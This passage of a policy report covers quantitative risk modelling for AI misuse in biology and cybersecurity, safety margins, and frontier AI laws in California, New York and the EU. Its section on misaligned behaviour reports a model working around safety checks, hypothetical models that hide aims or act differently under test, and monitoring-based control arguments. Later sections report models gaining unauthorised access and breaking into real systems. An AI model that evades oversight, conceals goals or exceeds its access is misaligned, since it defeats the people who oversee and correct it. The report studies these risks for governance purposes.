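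The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. In the model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year if nothing else changes. If one graduate in a million then attempted an attack each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. An uplift trial can measure the change in ability but not whether more people would attempt attacks if they were easier.

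### Models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are common, so a model of their risk should have better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The SaferAI project followed the steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first with little or no AI and then for AI systems with given benchmark scores. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from an expert's range and multiplied the values to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

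AI increased the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. The apparent decreases in the other two are doubtful. Those estimates came from language models simulating experts, and were based partly on the reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowered the averages.

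Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart those estimates can be, but the pattern matches the one in biology. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, while their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Across the whole scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

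Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also left out safeguards, assuming determined attackers could get past them. Their inputs became outdated quickly. The best AI system they considered had solved 55% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and they treated a perfect score as a future possibility. Anterola and colleagues reported a top score of about 93% in July 2026.

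Anterola and colleagues added a factor for how a developer releases a model. It is 1 for public access, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for downloadable weights. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

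The $67.9 billion figure is an illustration based mostly on the researchers' own assumptions. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, but the calculation leaves out any benefit to them. If AI let defenders prevent three-quarters of those added losses, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The estimated harm from public release would still exceed $1 billion, but the safeguard target would change from 1.5%.

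For biology, Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number because the evidence on attempts and harm was too thin, while Righetti was more willing to give one. Both choices make sense for their purpose. A rough estimate is good enough to show which unknown matters, but a regulator that wrote it into a rule would have trouble defending it.

Researchers have not settled how to build risk models for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways their systems might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, so any list of its failures will be incomplete. A risk calculation based on that list leaves out any failure the modellers did not think of.

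### Choosing a safety margin

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. A developer with a risk model can set the size of the margin by requiring the upper end of the estimated range, not just the central estimate, to stay below the limit. In Righetti's AI scenario, the upper end is about 12 times the central estimate. A developer that trusted that range and had a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need a central estimate below about 1 in 12,000.

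When an estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities, assuming the worst case for all of them overstates the margin needed. Five quantities that could each be off by up to a factor of three produce a combined error of 243 only if all five are off by the full factor in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three, the combined error has a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 12 (3 raised to the power √5).

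By the same arithmetic, research on the most uncertain quantity would shrink the margin most. Suppose the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of ten and four other quantities, including the uplift, by a factor of three each. The combined factor is about 24. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would reduce it to 9, compared with 20 for knowing the uplift exactly.

The errors in these estimates may not be independent. If one group of experts supplies every estimate and tends to be optimistic, the errors will all be in the same direction and the true factor will be closer to the worst case. A developer could guard against this by using a different panel for each quantity.

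Clymer and colleagues prefer cautious assumptions throughout, but they warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no benefit. Caution also compounds across steps, so a developer that picks the pessimistic end of all five ranges builds in the full factor of 243, perhaps without noticing. If the developer instead uses best estimates and adds a single margin at the end, others can see how cautious it has been.

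A margin can also be an amount of time. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak appears after release, but the risk takes three months to reach the limit because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month therefore has a margin of two months. The three-month figure depends on invented settings. The method also gives no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, so a developer of an open-weight model would need a wider margin from the start.

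### Why misaligned behaviour has no base rate

The misuse risk model starts from attackers, who existed before AI and have left some record. If an AI model itself pursues harmful aims, there is no earlier population to count and no control group without the model. No AI system has deliberately caused a catastrophe, so the rate can't be estimated from past cases either.

Records of smaller misconduct provide only part of the missing evidence. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, Anthropic would need to know how often such behaviour leads to serious harm. The records could also miss a model with a hidden aim, which might behave perfectly until it had a good opportunity to pursue that aim.

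The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it needs independent and representative trials. Copies of a model share their training, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and a million clean conversations are closer to one trial of that flaw than to a million. If the model can tell a test from real use, the tests aren't representative. Estimates of misuse also need representative tests, so Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model behaves the same way in a safeguard test as it does after release.

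Developers therefore argue from properties of the model and its surroundings. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims, based on capability tests, that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic's August risk report uses all three, and METR found the report's evidence weakest on safeguards and alignment.

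Control is the easiest of these to measure. If monitoring catches all 300 cases of misconduct that testers planted in a model's work, it probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like them. But a capable model might choose a method the testers did not include. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks still describe measures against loss of control as open research.

These arguments usually state their conclusions in words that could describe very different levels of risk. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment it did not know about, and "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Before any allowance for the models' limited skill, the risk of catastrophe is 0.3% if a reader takes those phrases to mean 1% and 70%, and 2% if a reader takes them to mean 5% and 60%. Numbers would be no more certain, but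 readers would know how large a risk Anthropic meant.

### The missing evidence

A developer that wanted to estimate the risk from a new model in late 2026 would lack most of the following:

- **Serious attempts.** Nobody has published a good count of people who tried to cause mass harm and failed, gave up or were caught. Police and intelligence agencies could publish a range without describing any case.
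- **Persistence and attraction.** Researchers know little about how long attackers keep trying, or whether a more helpful model would lead more people to start.
- **Success with current models.** This needs laboratory trials with a group working without AI, and trials in cybersecurity that compare attackers with and without a model.
- **Success across a whole attack.** Most biological tests concern planning and laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed tests of AI's effect on the later stages.
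- **Failed cyberattacks.** Murray and colleagues found that attackers and victims rarely disclose them, so success rates are hard to calculate. Security companies and insurers hold some of the data.
- **Safeguards in real use.** An estimate needs the rates at which people pass identity checks under false names, take over trusted accounts, escape monitoring and find working jailbreaks, as well as the chance that someone steals the weights.
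- **Benefits to defenders.** Without them, a model can estimate the harm that attackers do with AI but not the net effect of a release.
- **Misbehaviour by models.** Companies would need to count incidents and near misses in the same way, report how much use the counts cover, and show whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour outside them.
- **A record of past estimates.** Developers could publish what they expect to happen after each release, such as how many working jailbreaks outsiders will find in six months, and later publish how many they found.

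## What do laws and agreements require, and who could set the standard?

The main American and European rules on frontier AI require developers to produce some of the missing evidence, but none sets a limit on the acceptable probability of a catastrophe. California and New York require a developer to publish its own criteria and follow them. The European Union also expects the developer to justify those criteria to a regulator. Six companies have made further, voluntary promises to the White House.

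A law that only makes companies follow their own risk limits can allow one model and block another that is equally dangerous. Suppose Companies A and B each have a model with an estimated 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. Company A has published a limit of 1 in 1,000, and Company B a limit of 1 in 100,000. Under such a law, A could release its model but B could not. If a regulator instead set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for both, neither could. Requiring companies to publish and follow their own criteria therefore gives them a reason to make those criteria lenient or vague, though it at least lets critics see what they chose.

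### California's SB 53

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. The report proposed a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would publish more about their systems and risk assessments, and independent parties would check their claims. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and collecting reports of harm after release. It took no position on any particular bill.

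Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how far outside assessors were involved. They can include these summaries in a system card.

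The law doesn't require developers to run any particular test or hire an outside assessor. They could also comply without publishing what score would have changed their decision.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

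This definition gives a number for severity but none for probability, since "material" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. It determines only what a developer must assess and report, and nothing in the law forbids a release because the risk is too high.

Oddly, on a plain reading, the definition covers a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon but not one that helps a hacker carry out a billion-dollar attack while the hacker closely supervises it. It therefore includes help to people making weapons but mostly leaves out help to people carrying out cyberattacks. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Availability from a rival's chatbot alone doesn't qualify for this exclusion, which makes the definition stricter than some companies' own rules on marginal risk.

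Developers can redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. They send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries or companies' incident reports through records requests. Even the incident reports that legislators receive may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

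Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for the largest developers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state will have to learn of breaches from the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The objection is strong because the expert report had recommended independent verification. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

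### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. In that year, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study calls the law a critical first step but says some basic questions remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI that automates AI research.

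California could miss many of the near misses that a risk estimate needs because of how its law defines a reportable incident. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but according to the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. If nobody is hurt in such a case and the damage is modest, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

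In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

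That dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. An official settling it would have to interpret the company's text, because the law contains no separate standard for when a model needs such safeguards. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The amended law copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its publication duties almost word for word.

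The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed this limit, which was vague but was set by legislators rather than developers.

New York's law is still stronger than California's in some ways. The text of the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It might use this power to make developers publish their pass marks, but the law doesn't expressly allow it to set a maximum level of risk.

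### What the EU code asks about acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice that independent experts completed in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

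The code's rules on risk acceptance go further than those in the American laws. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The developer may add other measures, such as risk estimates, and must include at least one tier the model has not reached. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is adequate.

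The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the developer can't conclude that the risks are acceptable, it may not proceed until it has dealt with them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

The developer still chooses the level. It could define its highest tier as the ability to replace a whole team of weapons experts and argue that anything below that is acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office could reject the argument as inadequate, but neither the Act nor the code gives the office a probability or a number of deaths to compare with the developer's criteria. Like capability thresholds, the tiers leave out how many people will attempt an attack.

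The Commission can check a developer's claims better than California can. Signatories send it full reports, though the public may get only a summary. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
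| Testing | The developer chooses and describes its tests | The same | The developer must evaluate the model; the code usually expects outside evaluators too |
| Publication | A framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws | The same | Commercial secrets and the effectiveness of safeguards |
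| Unacceptable risk | Not defined | Not defined | The developer defines it and justifies the definition |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

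### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and that federal legislation might follow.

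On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

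The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but has no common standard to apply. Even a good standard for internal controls might only require a company to have a procedure for approving releases, without specifying what result should stop a release. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

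### Who could set a limit?

Whoever sets a limit on risk needs to understand the technology, be independent of the companies and have access to the evidence. They also need the authority to accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

| | Expertise | Independence | Access to evidence | Authority to accept risk for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers together | Strongest | Weak, because they profit from releases | Full for their own models, patchy for rivals' | None |
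| Standards body | Good if it can recruit outside the industry | Depends on who sits on its committees | Whatever its members share | None, unless a government adopts the standard |
| Regulator | Has to be built up | Good with secure funding | Good if the law compels disclosure | Delegated by the legislature |
| Auditors | Good but scarce | Depends on who pays them | Potentially deep | None |
| Legislature | Weak on technical detail | Accountable to voters but open to lobbying | Can demand evidence | Strongest |

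Developers could write a standard quickly through a group such as the Frontier Model Forum. But they would be deciding how much risk other people should bear from products they sell. They could more reasonably propose a figure for acceptable risk, publish the evidence for it and leave the decision to someone else.

A standards body would be most useful for setting methods, such as how many attacks a safeguard test should include or how to report elicitation. Its work would carry some weight under SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. But technical committees have no special claim to decide how many expected deaths are tolerable, and they often take years to agree.

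Auditors can measure a company against a criterion, but they can't legitimately set it. Demand for their work is growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what auditors do. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a new proposal to place independent auditors inside the leading companies.

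Koessler and colleagues favour having a regulator set the standard, and the US government already has some of the access a regulator would need. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But the public can't judge a review without knowing its criteria. In a coalition letter that September, ARI (2026) urged the President to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems.

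A legislature has the best claim to accept risk on the public's behalf, and California's has already chosen a threshold for severity. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 deaths, and the final law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators could also choose a probability, but they couldn't rewrite the tests every time a new model came out.

On 7 December 2026, a California senator introduced SB 27, a bill under which the government would set limits directly. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, and delay the use of new models for that work. It could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance, with the government adjusting the limits over time. Officials would still have to decide what chance of catastrophe the limits were meant to prevent.

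None of the five candidates does well on all four tests, so dividing the work among several bodies would be the most defensible arrangement. A legislature could set the maximum tolerable risk, and a regulator could translate it into capability thresholds and safeguard requirements, using methods from a standards body. Auditors would check each company's evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals work in a similar way, although the commission set the limit on deaths itself, using powers Congress gave it.

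### Objections to an outside standard

The industry might capture the process. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. The pool of experts is also small, and people move between government, research and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California expert report and helped write the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic. One of his co-authors now works at the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they make it harder to find a regulator that is both expert and independent of the industry. Letting developers set the standard wouldn't solve the problem, because the industry would then have complete control over the standard.

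Another objection is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point. This is a good reason not to write a particular virology test into law, but a weaker reason to avoid a limit on deaths, which doesn't depend on the latest model or benchmark. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks, and finds that SB 53 meets the paper's principles for governing AI only partially or vaguely.

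Cost is a problem for smaller companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports critics' concern that even the law's disclosure rules could burden developers and inhibit innovation. Those rules mostly require documents that the leading developers already produce, and smaller companies have lighter duties. Mandatory experiments would cost more. A large laboratory trial, at $1.9 million in wages, would take about 0.4% of the yearly revenue of a company earning $500 million, but almost 10% for one earning $20 million. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but they can also release dangerous models, especially if they publish the weights. Public funding for the trials would be better than exempting the riskiest models from them.

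A strict standard could also put one country's developers at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. European law reduces this problem by covering any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it built the model. But a foreign developer can stay out of that market and still release weights that someone uses to harm Europeans, so a national limit can't control the total risk.

International agreement would help, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that international meetings have shifted from safety towards investment and adoption, while the US government has opposed state rules on frontier AI. It also identifies an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Governments could build on this by agreeing on how to measure and report risk before they agree on a limit. Each could then set its own limit using comparable figures, although people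 in a cautious country would still be exposed to models that a less cautious one allows.
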